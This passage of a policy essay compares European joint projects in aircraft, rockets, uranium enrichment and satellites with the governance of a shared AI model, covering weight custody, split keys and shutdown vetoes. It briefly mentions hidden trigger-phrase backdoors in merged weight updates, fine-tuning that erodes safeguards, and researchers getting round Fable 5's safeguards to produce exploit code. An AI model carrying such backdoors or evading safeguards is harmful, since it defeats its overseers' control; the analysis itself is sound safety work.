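Kingsley-Jones, writing for the aviation magazine Flight, put more weight on an over-ambitious timetable. Airbus was still developing the aircraft while it increased production, so technicians had to replace or modify many of the hundreds of wiring harnesses in each one. The two explanations are compatible, because incompatible software caused the mismatch and the rush meant Airbus discovered its extent only after several aircraft were on the production line.

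The fault was expensive but easy to see. A cable that is too short does not reach its socket, so the problem showed up in the factory rather than in flight. Software faults are often harder to notice.

### The A400M: engine software and a separate crash

The A400M is a military transport aircraft that Airbus developed for a group of European governments. In 2003, after European governments pressed for a European engine, Airbus chose a new engine from a consortium of British, French, German and Spanish companies over an offer from Pratt & Whitney Canada. The consortium then struggled to produce the evidence that civil certification required for the engine's control software. This was one reason the aircraft did not fly until December 2009, nearly two years late.

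The political choice made this problem more likely because it gave a difficult new engine to a consortium that firms from four countries had set up for the purpose. The choice does not fully explain the problem, since another supplier's engine would also have needed control software and certification. Safety depended on the certifying authority being outside the consortium and able to withhold approval. As a result, the missing evidence delayed the aircraft rather than allowing it into service with unproven software.

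Separately from the certification delay, an A400M crashed near Seville in May 2015, killing four people. Early reports suggested that a software glitch had shut down several engines, and five countries grounded their aircraft, according to Fortune (2015). After a review of the flight recorders, Airbus Group's head of strategy, Marwan Lahoud, blamed a serious quality problem in final assembly rather than a software bug. Airbus said it was too early to settle on a single cause.

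The division of work explains this crash only indirectly, if at all. The Spanish news site El Confidencial quoted unnamed sources who claimed that Airbus had neglected safety procedures during assembly to make up for development delays. Work-sharing contributed to the crash if those sources were right and if it had caused some of the delays, but neither claim has strong support.

### Ariane under French lead

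Having learned from Europa, France offered in December 1972 to build a new rocket, later called Ariane. Under the terms Krige and Russo describe, France would bear the development risks and its partners would contribute about 40 per cent of the cost. The French space agency would run the project through a French lead contractor, which could choose foreign suppliers on cost, timing and quality.

The other large members got projects of their own. Germany led Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the American space shuttle, and Britain led a maritime communications satellite. In the negotiations, Germany offered about 18.5 per cent of Ariane's cost, and France offered 10 per cent of Spacelab's. This arrangement let the governments share prestige and work without dividing one rocket among countries. Ariane still had some national shares. Britain's contribution of 1.8 per cent came with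 a contract for the guidance system, but the lead contractor was responsible for making the parts fit.

Ariane first flew successfully in 1979. French leadership was probably one reason for its success, but the rocket also used less ambitious technology than ELDO's planned successor to Europa, and its engineers could learn from a decade of European failures.

Interface errors can still occur when a project has a lead contractor. The first Ariane 5 was lost in June 1996 when both of its inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's position and movement, failed at the same moment, about 36 seconds into the launch sequence. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) describes how the engine nozzles then swung to their limits, and the rocket veered and self-destructed as designed. The systems reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up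 sideways speed faster, which produced a number too large for the program to handle. The backup ran the same software, so it failed in the same way.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* called for clear authority and simple interfaces between the partners. It also called for engineers to list every hidden assumption in the code about values from other equipment, and to test the complete system with as much real hardware as possible. Each part of the Ariane 5 guidance system could pass a test based on its own specification. The error was in the specification, which omitted the new rocket's trajectory.

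### FCAS: a fight over who leads

Leading a project brings work, know-how and prestige, so members can fight over the lead just as they fight over a site. This happened in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France and Germany launched in 2017 and Spain later joined. Its main component was a fighter jet to replace French Rafales and German and Spanish Eurofighters. Dassault Aviation represented France, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain.

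On 8 June 2026 France and Germany announced that they would abandon their joint fighter because the companies involved could not agree, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. Airbus and Dassault had shaken hands on the project eight years earlier, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026). Dassault's head, Eric Trappier, had insisted that his company could build the aircraft alone. A French official said the German authorities thought they could not put any more pressure on the companies.

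The partners have since made separate plans. Within days, Airbus, seven other German companies and a group of Spanish firms formed Team Gen 6 to continue work on a new fighter (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*). By September, France was speeding up work on an improved Rafale that would fly alongside drones and should serve deep into the 2030s (Newdick, 2026, *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*). At the end of October, Airbus was looking at the rival fighter that Britain, Japan and Italy are building (Euronews, 2026, *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse*).

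France's defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested would help France keep working on a fighter through 2040. But if France and Germany each develop a fighter alone, the square-root rule implies that each will pay about 41 per cent more than it would have as one of two partners.

This was a coordination failure only to the extent that the two governments' needs were similar. France wanted an aircraft that could fly from its carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany did not need the same things, so part of the dispute was a disagreement about what to build. The quarrel between the companies looks more like a failure to bargain. France got its lead in Ariane by covering most of the cost and backing its partners' projects, but the FCAS governments never agreed on comparable terms.

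### Which parts of model development can members divide?

A federation that builds an AI model faces the same choice between using one integrator and dividing the work into many national parts. Project Tapestry is an attempt to divide the work from the start. It comes from the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open AI. The Alliance held the first planning workshop in Paris in May 2026.

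In the design described in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), participants start from a shared base model. Each trains it further on its own data and computers, then sends back a weight update, meaning the changes this training made to the model's numbers. The consortium reviews the updates, merges them into the base and sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats. Participants can also adapt their own copies, do safety work on them and deploy them locally. This is still a plan, and when the workshop ended, the AI Alliance had yet to choose a starting model or test merging updates between two sites.

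Data is the easiest part to divide. Members know their own languages best, and their laws may forbid sending some records abroad. Tapestry would accept four kinds of data: data that everyone can share, data that the consortium can use for training but not pass on, data that stays with its owner while only the weight updates leave, and data for local models that the consortium never sees.

One member's failure to filter its data can undo the filtering done by the others. If six members remove instructions for making dangerous pathogens from their data and the seventh does not, the model may still learn them. If members never share their data, they cannot check each other's filtering directly. At the workshop, Hector Liu, who works on the K2 family of models in Abu Dhabi, argued for records that trace each version's behaviour back to its training data. A consortium could use these records to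 find the source of a problem, but it would still depend on each member to keep them honestly.

**Pre-training**, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data, is much harder to divide. In a conventional run, thousands of chips work on the same weights and constantly exchange results, so one team has to control the settings. Tapestry's method lets members work separately for a while before merging their results, with weight updates as the interface between them.

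Tapestry borrows its review process from open-source software, where maintainers inspect each change before they accept it. Programmers can read a software change line by line, but a weight update may consist of billions of small changes to numbers, and reviewers cannot tell what it does by reading them. They have to test the model's behaviour instead. These tests might miss a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. Two updates could also be harmless separately but cause a problem together.

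Safety also depends on how the consortium merges members' updates. If it takes a simple average of updates from seven members, a change that only one member made keeps a seventh of its size. That could weaken sabotage by one member, but it could also weaken safety training that only one member did. Dean Wampler of IBM, who helps lead Tapestry's technical design, told the workshop that averaging would not be enough. He discussed audits, a full history of versions and the ability to undo individual updates. Undoing an update may be only a partial remedy, because other members could already have trained on a base that contained it. Subtracting the original change would not remove its effects on their later updates.

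**Post-training** turns the trained model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Members can easily divide this work because each can adapt its own copy to its laws and languages. Developers also do much of their safety work at this stage, and Tapestry allows members to do it locally.

This division of work could reproduce the gap in Europa's third stage. The team responsible for the base model could assume that members will add safeguards, while members assume that the base is already safe. Researchers have found that further training can weaken a model's existing safeguards even when the new data is harmless, so testing the base provides little evidence about the safety of a member's adapted copy. The consortium would need to specify which safeguards the base must have and which each member must add.

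Tapestry's goal of protecting participants from "capture" makes this more important. Christopher Nguyễn, one of the workshop's organisers, wants the design to guarantee that nobody can take the model away from a participant after a change of strategy. That guarantee would also cover a faulty version, so the consortium could only send a correction and hope that every member installed it.

**Testing** benefits from being shared. Seven teams working in their own languages will probably find faults that one team would miss. But separate tests of the parts would not have caught the Ariane 5 error, so someone must also test the complete system, including the filters and tools that surround the model. The amount of testing also grows with the number of members and releases. If seven members each adapt the base model and the consortium releases a new one every three months, there are 28 adapted versions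 to test each year.

Members also need to know that they are testing the same version of the system. A filter that one member tuned to catch dangerous answers from the January model might miss them when the April model phrases them differently. At Airbus, incompatible software versions produced cables that did not fit, but an AI system with mismatched parts could go on giving fluent answers. Users might not notice the problem until someone made a request that the filter was supposed to stop.

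These differences suggest dividing the work so that members collect data, adapt models and test them in their own languages, while a single team runs pre-training and has the authority to reject any update. That team would also need to be accountable for the merged model, and testers who did not report to it would need access to the complete system. Tapestry's plan includes review rights like those of open-source maintainers, but after the workshop the AI Alliance was still working out the governance that would determine who holds them.

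## Who controls what a joint project produces

Even after members agree on the site and the work, they can disagree about the result. A share in a project normally entitles its owner to part of the profits, and to part of the assets if the project closes. Control rights are separate powers to use, copy and modify what the project produces, to export it (pass it to someone outside the project) and to switch it off. In an AI project, using the model means sending it requests, copying it means holding the weights, and modifying it means training it further.

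A member can have any of these rights without the others. Governments that buy computing time at the EU's gigafactories, for instance, get no claim on the models that other customers train there. In uranium enrichment, satellite navigation and fighter aircraft, governments have paid their share and then found they lacked the right they needed.

### Urenco: a veto for each government

An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent of it, most power plants need about 3.5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 93 per cent. The same kinds of machine can enrich uranium for either purpose. IAEA (2005), a report by experts for the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent takes six-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

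Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop the gas centrifuge through joint companies that became Urenco. The treaty text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), sets up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government. The committee must make every decision unanimously, so each government has a veto over matters such as exports, licences, transfers of know-how and the siting of major plants. The companies must obey the committee's directives. No member government may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership or help a country without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

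Possession was divided too. The enrichment plants were in Britain and the Netherlands, and West Germany assembled centrifuges.

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete nuclear industry, from enrichment to reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Brazil was a military dictatorship and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil wanted Urenco's centrifuges, but Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the transfer (Bandarra, 2021, *From Bonn with love*). West Germany instead offered its own jet-nozzle process, which used far more energy but fell outside the Treaty of Almelo.

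The partners then fought over fuel, because Brazil needed enriched uranium from Urenco until its own plant worked. The Netherlands approved the supply in the Joint Committee in March 1976, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, but the Dutch cabinet was divided over the safeguards. The Dutch government then refused to authorise exports unless Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It feared that Brazil would make a crude bomb from the plutonium in used fuel, as India had done in 1974. Bandarra adds that the Dutch also feared American retaliation against their plant at Almelo.

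Britain and West Germany did not want to reopen terms they considered settled. Both threatened to leave the treaty in 1981, when members could first give a year's notice. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) judged in February 1978 that the Dutch had little leverage. Their partners could have claimed enormous damages if the Netherlands had blocked the expansion of Almelo, and seemed likely to supply Brazil by themselves even if that destroyed the consortium. Some West German businessmen hoped the Dutch would refuse, giving them an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, in Germany. In March the British energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that there was "no need for a veto" (Hansard 1978). The Dutch parliament approved the supply in June.

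The Dutch did get assurances from Brazil and West Germany in return for the delay. Tractatenblad's *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1978) contains the notes that the Netherlands and Brazil exchanged on 1 September 1978. Brazil promised not to use the uranium, or any material it made from it, for explosives. It would need West German consent to re-export any of this material, and would store any plutonium under an international scheme or, failing that, one that the four governments would design. Overheid.nl's *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1978) reproduces notes from three days later, in which West Germany promised to get Dutch agreement before consenting to any re-export.

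Brazil had already accepted the plutonium terms in January, as a British minister said in Hansard's *Brazil uranium supplies*. Eight more months of argument mainly produced a Dutch statement that one of the two schemes would be ready before any reprocessing began. The Dutch right to a say over re-exports covered only uranium from the Netherlands, so under the wording of the notes it no longer applied once Urenco gave the Brazilian work to its British plant at Capenhurst in 1981.

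On balance the vetoes helped safety, though the technology veto achieved more than the fuel veto. It kept the best enrichment method out of the deal, while the fuel veto improved the terms of a sale that went ahead anyway. The plutonium clause may never have mattered, because Germany, according to WISE International, sold Brazil a reactor but never an enrichment or reprocessing plant. A veto over exports also does not prevent theft, and by the end of 1975 A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from Urenco's supply chain to Pakistan.

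### Eurodif: a stake without any fuel

France set up the Eurodif consortium in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Iran soon took over Sweden's 10 per cent share, which it held indirectly. By 1977 Iran owned 40 per cent of a company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, according to an American report quoted in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

The formal rule let partners buy enriched uranium in proportion to their stakes, but the plant was in France and subject only to French law. France also ran the plant and kept the technology to itself. Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 and paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

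Iran was the first to break off the Eurodif arrangement, although Iranian officials now cite it as a case of France withholding fuel that Iran had paid for. After the 1979 revolution the new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the contract and stopped paying. Iran then demanded its loan back, while France demanded compensation for the cancelled orders. They settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion. By then it had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. Iran was still an indirect shareholder, but France said the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif.

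The arrangement protected the technology well. Iran learned nothing about enrichment from its investment, and for this reason the IAEA report describes Eurodif as a better model than Urenco for preventing the spread of weapons. But France's refusal to deliver fuel gave Iran an argument for enriching uranium at home. Nephew and Clawson (2025) report in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* that Iranian officials say they can never again rely only on foreign fuel. Iran also seems to want to keep the option of building a weapon, so it might have built its own plants even if France had delivered.

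Partners on better terms with France had problems too. Italy had to pay for its 23 per cent of the output even when its nuclear programme shrank and it could not use the fuel. When Eurodif needed to replace its ageing technology, the other shareholders had to trust France's confidential assessment of the risks. A member with only hosted access to an AI model would likewise have to trust the host's assurance that a new version was safe.

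### Galileo: the encrypted signal

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for governments. Armed forces and emergency services can use the encrypted signal when others are jammed or switched off. The European Union's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011) gives every member state unlimited access to the encrypted signal. A country outside the EU needs two agreements, one on protecting secrets and one on the terms of access. The access agreement can let the country's firms make receivers, but not the security modules inside them. A security centre issues the keys to national authorities, which pass them on to users, so a government's receivers can stop working if it no longer gets keys.

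Britain had a strong claim to Galileo, though not a legal one. It had paid about 12 per cent of the project's annual budget and won about 15 per cent of the contracts, and a firm based in Britain was developing the signal's encryption, according to the Centre for European Reform's *A hitchhiker’s guide to Galileo and Brexit* (2018). The Independent put Britain's spending at £1.2 billion. Some of Galileo's sensor stations stood on British overseas territories, as LSE's *Britain will be scrambling hard to put Galileo at the centre* (2018) notes. But under the EU's decision, hosting a station does not by itself give a country access.

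After Britain voted to leave the EU, the other members began to exclude it from discussions about the system's future security. The UK Government objected strongly in a technical note of May 2018. The defence minister Guto Bebb told a House of Commons committee that unrestricted access to the signal was a red line. Britain also wanted to help design the signal and sit on the committees that govern it, but the EU would not let an outsider do either.

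Britain gave up Galileo's encrypted signal in December 2018 because British security officials thought it unsafe to rely on a signal that Britain had not been fully involved in developing, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018). The rules allowed Britain to negotiate for use of the signal, but it also wanted to be able to check the system, so it lost access partly by its own choice. Britain kept the open signal, but its industry lost its role in the programme, according to Agence Europe's *United Kingdom will no longer participate in European Galileo and EGNOS programmes*.

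The restriction had a sound security reason, because a breach by one user of the encrypted signal can expose the others. But it also deprived the EU of some of the engineers who knew the encryption best, and Britain warned that moving all of that security work elsewhere would not be straightforward. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the security benefit outweighed these drawbacks.

### The F-35: aircraft that depend on their maker

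The F-35 partners own their aircraft and keep them at their own bases, but the United States controls the software. Britain, the only top-tier partner, had put about $2 billion into development. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft without enough technology to operate them independently. George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced a settlement in May, and Britain signed the next agreement in December. In 2009 the Pentagon's programme office confirmed that no partner would receive the source code. The rights to modify the aircraft are limited and do not include copying its software. Partners can have data files on enemy radars and missiles adapted to their needs at American facilities, and Israel negotiated the right to add some of its own electronics.

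In 2025, the Pentagon denied that the aircraft has a remote "kill switch". The Pentagon has little need for one, because the fighter becomes less useful each month once it stops getting spare parts and software updates.

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft and made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 it took delivery of a Russian S-400 air defence system, and within days the United States removed Turkey from the programme. American officials argued that the S-400's radar could collect data that would help detect the F-35, and that Russia might obtain it. Turkey's first aircraft were still at a training base in Arizona, so the United States kept them. Turkey's manufacturing contracts gave it some leverage, and its firms went on supplying parts while the Pentagon spent hundreds of millions of dollars moving the work elsewhere.

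If the American assessment of the S-400's radar was right, expelling Turkey from the F-35 program protected every other country that flies the aircraft. The expulsion did not achieve its wider aim, because Turkey kept the S-400. The United States could act quickly because it did not need the other partners' consent, so it could expel any of them in the same way.

### What changes when the product is a file

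Possession decided the outcome at Eurodif and in the Turkish case, and control of the keys gave the EU the stronger position over Galileo. At Urenco, the Dutch veto lost much of its force once the partners could make the same fuel elsewhere. A model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy has the whole product.

Fuel also runs out, so Brazil would have needed new deliveries every few years, and Urenco could have stopped them if Brazil broke its promises. Weights don't run out, so a decision to export them is permanent. The supplier keeps some influence because models become outdated and the holder will want the next version, much as F-35 owners want updates. This influence is weakest in the first months, when the model is most capable relative to others and misuse could do the most harm.

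Inspectors can check promises about uranium by weighing it and comparing the result with the records. They also analyse tiny particles on surfaces, which can reveal enrichment above the declared level. Copying a file of model weights, however, leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. Brazil's promise not to re-export without consent would therefore be very hard to verify if it covered model weights, as would a promise not to remove a model's safeguards through further training.

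The Treaty of Almelo's clause that keeps a government bound by its duties on secrecy, safeguards and non-proliferation after it withdraws would be worth copying. Without such a clause, a member of an AI project could leave with the weights and have no further duties to its former partners. The clause would give those partners a legal claim if the member broke its duties, though they might never discover the breach.

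### Three ways to hold the weights

**Copies held by several members** protect best against cut-off, provided each member has enough chips to run the model. They also give each member every control right in practice, regardless of the contract. In the earlier example of seven copies, the yearly chance of at least one theft was about 30 per cent. Misuse is a further risk, because a member could remove the safeguards for its own intelligence service and nobody else could stop it.

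**Hosted-only access** resembles Eurodif. One host keeps the weights, and the other members send it requests. Thieves have only one target, and the host can watch for misuse and correct a fault for everyone at once. But the host can read its partners' requests unless the system hides them, and it can cut the partners off, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

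**Split keys** let members store encrypted weights that none of them can open alone. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each of three members gets a different point on the line. Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. With more complicated curves, a project can require four members out of seven, or all seven.

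Suppose that thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of obtaining any one member's share of the key. Suppose also that when the project has a good reason to unlock the weights, each member has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing. If members act independently, the results are:

| Members needed to unlock | Yearly chance that thieves can rebuild the key | Chance that members unlock the weights when they should |
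|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | almost 100% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 99.7% |
| 7 of 7 | less than one in a billion | 48% |

With these invented figures, requiring four of the seven members removes nearly all of the theft risk and barely reduces reliability. Requiring all seven would lock the members out about half the time. The calculation treats thefts and refusals as independent, which makes the scheme look better than it is, because one flaw in shared software could expose several shares, and allied governments may refuse together.

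A more serious weakness is that split keys protect a stored file much better than a running model. Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them. Some chips can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. That makes copying harder, but members must then trust the chip's designer, which for most AI chips is an American company.

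Members can combine hosted access with split keys. One host would run the model, and a second country would keep an encrypted backup that the members could unlock together if the host cut them off. This has two rough precedents in nuclear fuel. Kazakhstan hosts an international reserve of reactor fuel for countries that lose their supplier. Urenco has a "black box" plant in the United States, where the Americans have no access to the technology inside. Nephew and Clawson warn against relying on a black-box plant in Iran, because a host that seizes a plant can use it regardless of the contract. An encrypted backup is safer in this respect, because a host that seizes the file cannot open it.

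The backup would need chips to run on, and somebody would have to pay to keep them available. The members would also have to decide whether a cut-off was justified. A host that stops serving a partner may be blackmailing it, or may have caught it using the model to attack power grids. Fuel reserves raise the same problem, and the IAEA report called for a neutral process to judge whether a country that had lost its supplier was keeping its own promises. For AI, the host could give evidence in such a process but should not have a veto over unlocking the backup, since a host with a veto could cut off its partners and then stop them from using the backup.

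The IAEA experts concluded that Urenco's arrangement suits partners that already have the technology, and Eurodif's suits groups in which most do not. The same division makes sense for model weights. Sharing copies among members that could each train a similar model adds little to what they can already do, though each copy is another target for thieves. Giving a copy to a member that could not have trained one spreads a dangerous capability, so hosted access with a backup seems the better starting point for most federations.

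### Vetoes on release and vetoes on shutdown

Requiring a unanimous vote makes a reckless release unlikely. If each of seven members independently had an even chance of wrongly approving a dangerous export, all seven would approve it less than 1 per cent of the time. But the same rule can also block an order to shut a model down in an emergency. If each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the danger in time and voting to stop, the chance that all seven do so is 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3 per cent.

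Members can also have selfish reasons to vote against a shutdown. Some will depend on the model for public services, and others may suspect that the member raising the alarm wants to slow down a rival. The Dutch met this kind of resistance at Urenco. Before March 1976, they could have refused to supply Brazil, but once they had agreed to the supply in the Joint Committee, their partners treated any new condition as a breach of the bargain.

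As in the joint-decision trap, when members fail to agree, things stay as they are, so an export does not go ahead but a running model keeps running. A project can make a failure to agree stop the model instead, by having permission to run it expire each week unless members supply their shares of the key again. If renewal needs all seven members, any one of them can stop the model, and the chance that it stops in the emergency above is 99.8 per cent. If renewal needs only four, the model stops when at least four refuse, and the chance falls to 71 per cent.

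If one member can stop everything, it may demand a better site or more contracts in return for its share of the key. A weekly renewal is also too slow for an emergency that unfolds in hours. The federation could address both problems by letting any member halt the model immediately for a few days and requiring a majority to extend the halt. A member could still abuse this power, but each halt would be short, and its partners could limit how often it uses the power.

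None of these rules works once members hold their own usable copies. A complete shutdown then requires all seven governments to switch off their own machines. On the same assumptions, the chance that they all do so in time is again about 3 per cent.

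## Europe's struggle for access to American frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the European Union spent five months seeking access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it had not paid for and did not host. The American company Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Mythos could find security flaws in software, and write code to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled human experts. The EU was in a similar position to a partner with hosted-only access, except that it had no contract to appeal to.

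Anthropic restricted the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase among the launch partners, which included no European bank.

### Many requests for one model

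Britain got early access to Mythos Preview. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a detailed study of the model's cyber abilities within six days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also approached Anthropic on its own but only got as far as discussions, according to heise online's *Anthropic*.

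Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos, partly to avoid "competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). The European Central Bank asked eurozone banks how they were preparing for AI-powered attacks. When the euro area's finance ministers met on 4 May, Spain's Carlos Cuerpo wanted access for European companies and suggested using the AI Act to get it. Officials at the meeting complained that they were judging the danger on rumours, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Switzerland's financial regulator, by contrast, warned that immediate, broad access could give banks more findings than they could handle.

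The Commission conducted the EU's talks with Anthropic, which briefed it on the model's capabilities and risks but declined to attend a European Parliament hearing in early May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI saw an opportunity to offer the Commission a rival cyber model, and did so through George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks. Osborne said that OpenAI had also begun contacting member states, as LaCasse reported along with the offer in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

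Anthropic could not decide alone which organisations got access to its model. The White House opposed its plan to add about 70, according to The Next Web, on the grounds that nobody could safely distribute a model that writes exploits and that the secure facilities and monitoring for a larger group did not yet exist. The US National Security Agency was already using the model.

### An offer without a connection

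Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May. After a meeting there on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Press reports counted ENISA among them, but an agency official said ENISA had no active access.

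Part of the remaining work was on the European side. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source told Pisonero Hernández that the talks had moved on to an "appropriate framework" for secure access. Neither side published the terms in dispute, but The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* suggests that they probably included how ENISA could share its findings with member states. Any union would find this hard to settle, because a list of unrepaired flaws becomes more likely to leak as more governments receive it.

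### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

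The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic then trained an additional filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

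Washington approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners kept waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic consulted the US government about them.

The order covered only the two new models, so some early partners kept access to the older Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco among them, and reports that ENISA was cut off. ENISA had no working connection in early June, so it probably lost only the prospect of access. If ENISA had connected to the Preview before 12 June, it might have kept that access, although Dragos and Cisco are both American.

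### Where the five months went

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use it only for defence and did not receive the newest version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

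| Period in 2026 | Days | Main known obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 29 May | 52 | No offer to an EU body; White House opposed to wider access |
| 29 May to 12 June | 14 | Terms and secure arrangements for ENISA |
| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | US export controls |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | Terms of access, American consultations over foreign partners, or both |

The export controls drew the most attention but directly account for only 18 of the 156 days. The last period is the longest and the hardest to explain. It may have been slightly shorter than the table shows, because ENISA could have started testing before the Commission confirmed it.

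### Did separate approaches weaken the common one?

Some Europeans got access before ENISA. British financial institutions had it by the start of June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the June expansion included organisations in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. Anthropic said it had chosen partners whose software was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. There is no public evidence that the government of any EU member state made its own deal for access.

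Separate access can still divide a union. Once the largest members' power companies and hospitals are in the programme, their governments have less reason to insist on access for an EU agency or smaller members. OpenAI's direct contacts with national governments made a similar division possible.

The timing offers little evidence that this happened. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA before it announced the new partners, and the requests from ministers, central bankers and the Commission were mostly compatible. The Next Web credits their combined pressure with persuading Anthropic. OpenAI's approach may also have helped, since Anthropic made its offer less than three weeks after that approach became public, but the sequence alone does not prove it.

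The variety of requests made it less clear what Europe wanted. A bank that wants to scan its own payment system needs a working tool, a regulator needs to examine the model, and a finance minister may only need a reliable briefing. Anthropic could satisfy one of these requests and leave the others open, as it did with its offer to ENISA.

### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August the Commission has had its own legal route to access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the steps. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the office's panel of scientific experts warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical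 means, including source code.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although Christoph puts the maximum at 1 per cent.

This power lets the Commission examine a model, but it does not entitle a bank to use one or ENISA to search European software with one, so it would not have given Cuerpo what he wanted. It also applies only if the developer makes the model available in the EU. Mythos Preview may not have met that condition, because it went to a closed and mainly American group. Fable 5 is a much clearer case because it is on general sale. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so the office could learn a good deal about Mythos by evaluating Fable, but nobody has tested whether it could insist on seeing Mythos itself, which has fewer safeguards.

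The heaviest sanction, removing a model from the European market, would also deprive Europe of the access it was asking for, so a fine is a more believable threat. Neither would solve the problem if another American order forbade the developer to give foreigners access, since the company would then have to break one government's law to obey the other's.

The Commission has begun to use the first of these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. As of early December 2026, the Commission has made no publicly known formal demand for access to a model. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by agreement, though the new powers may have given the Commission more leverage in the last weeks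 of the talks. In May, the Commission's spokesman had said it would use the powers to get access to Mythos "if needed".

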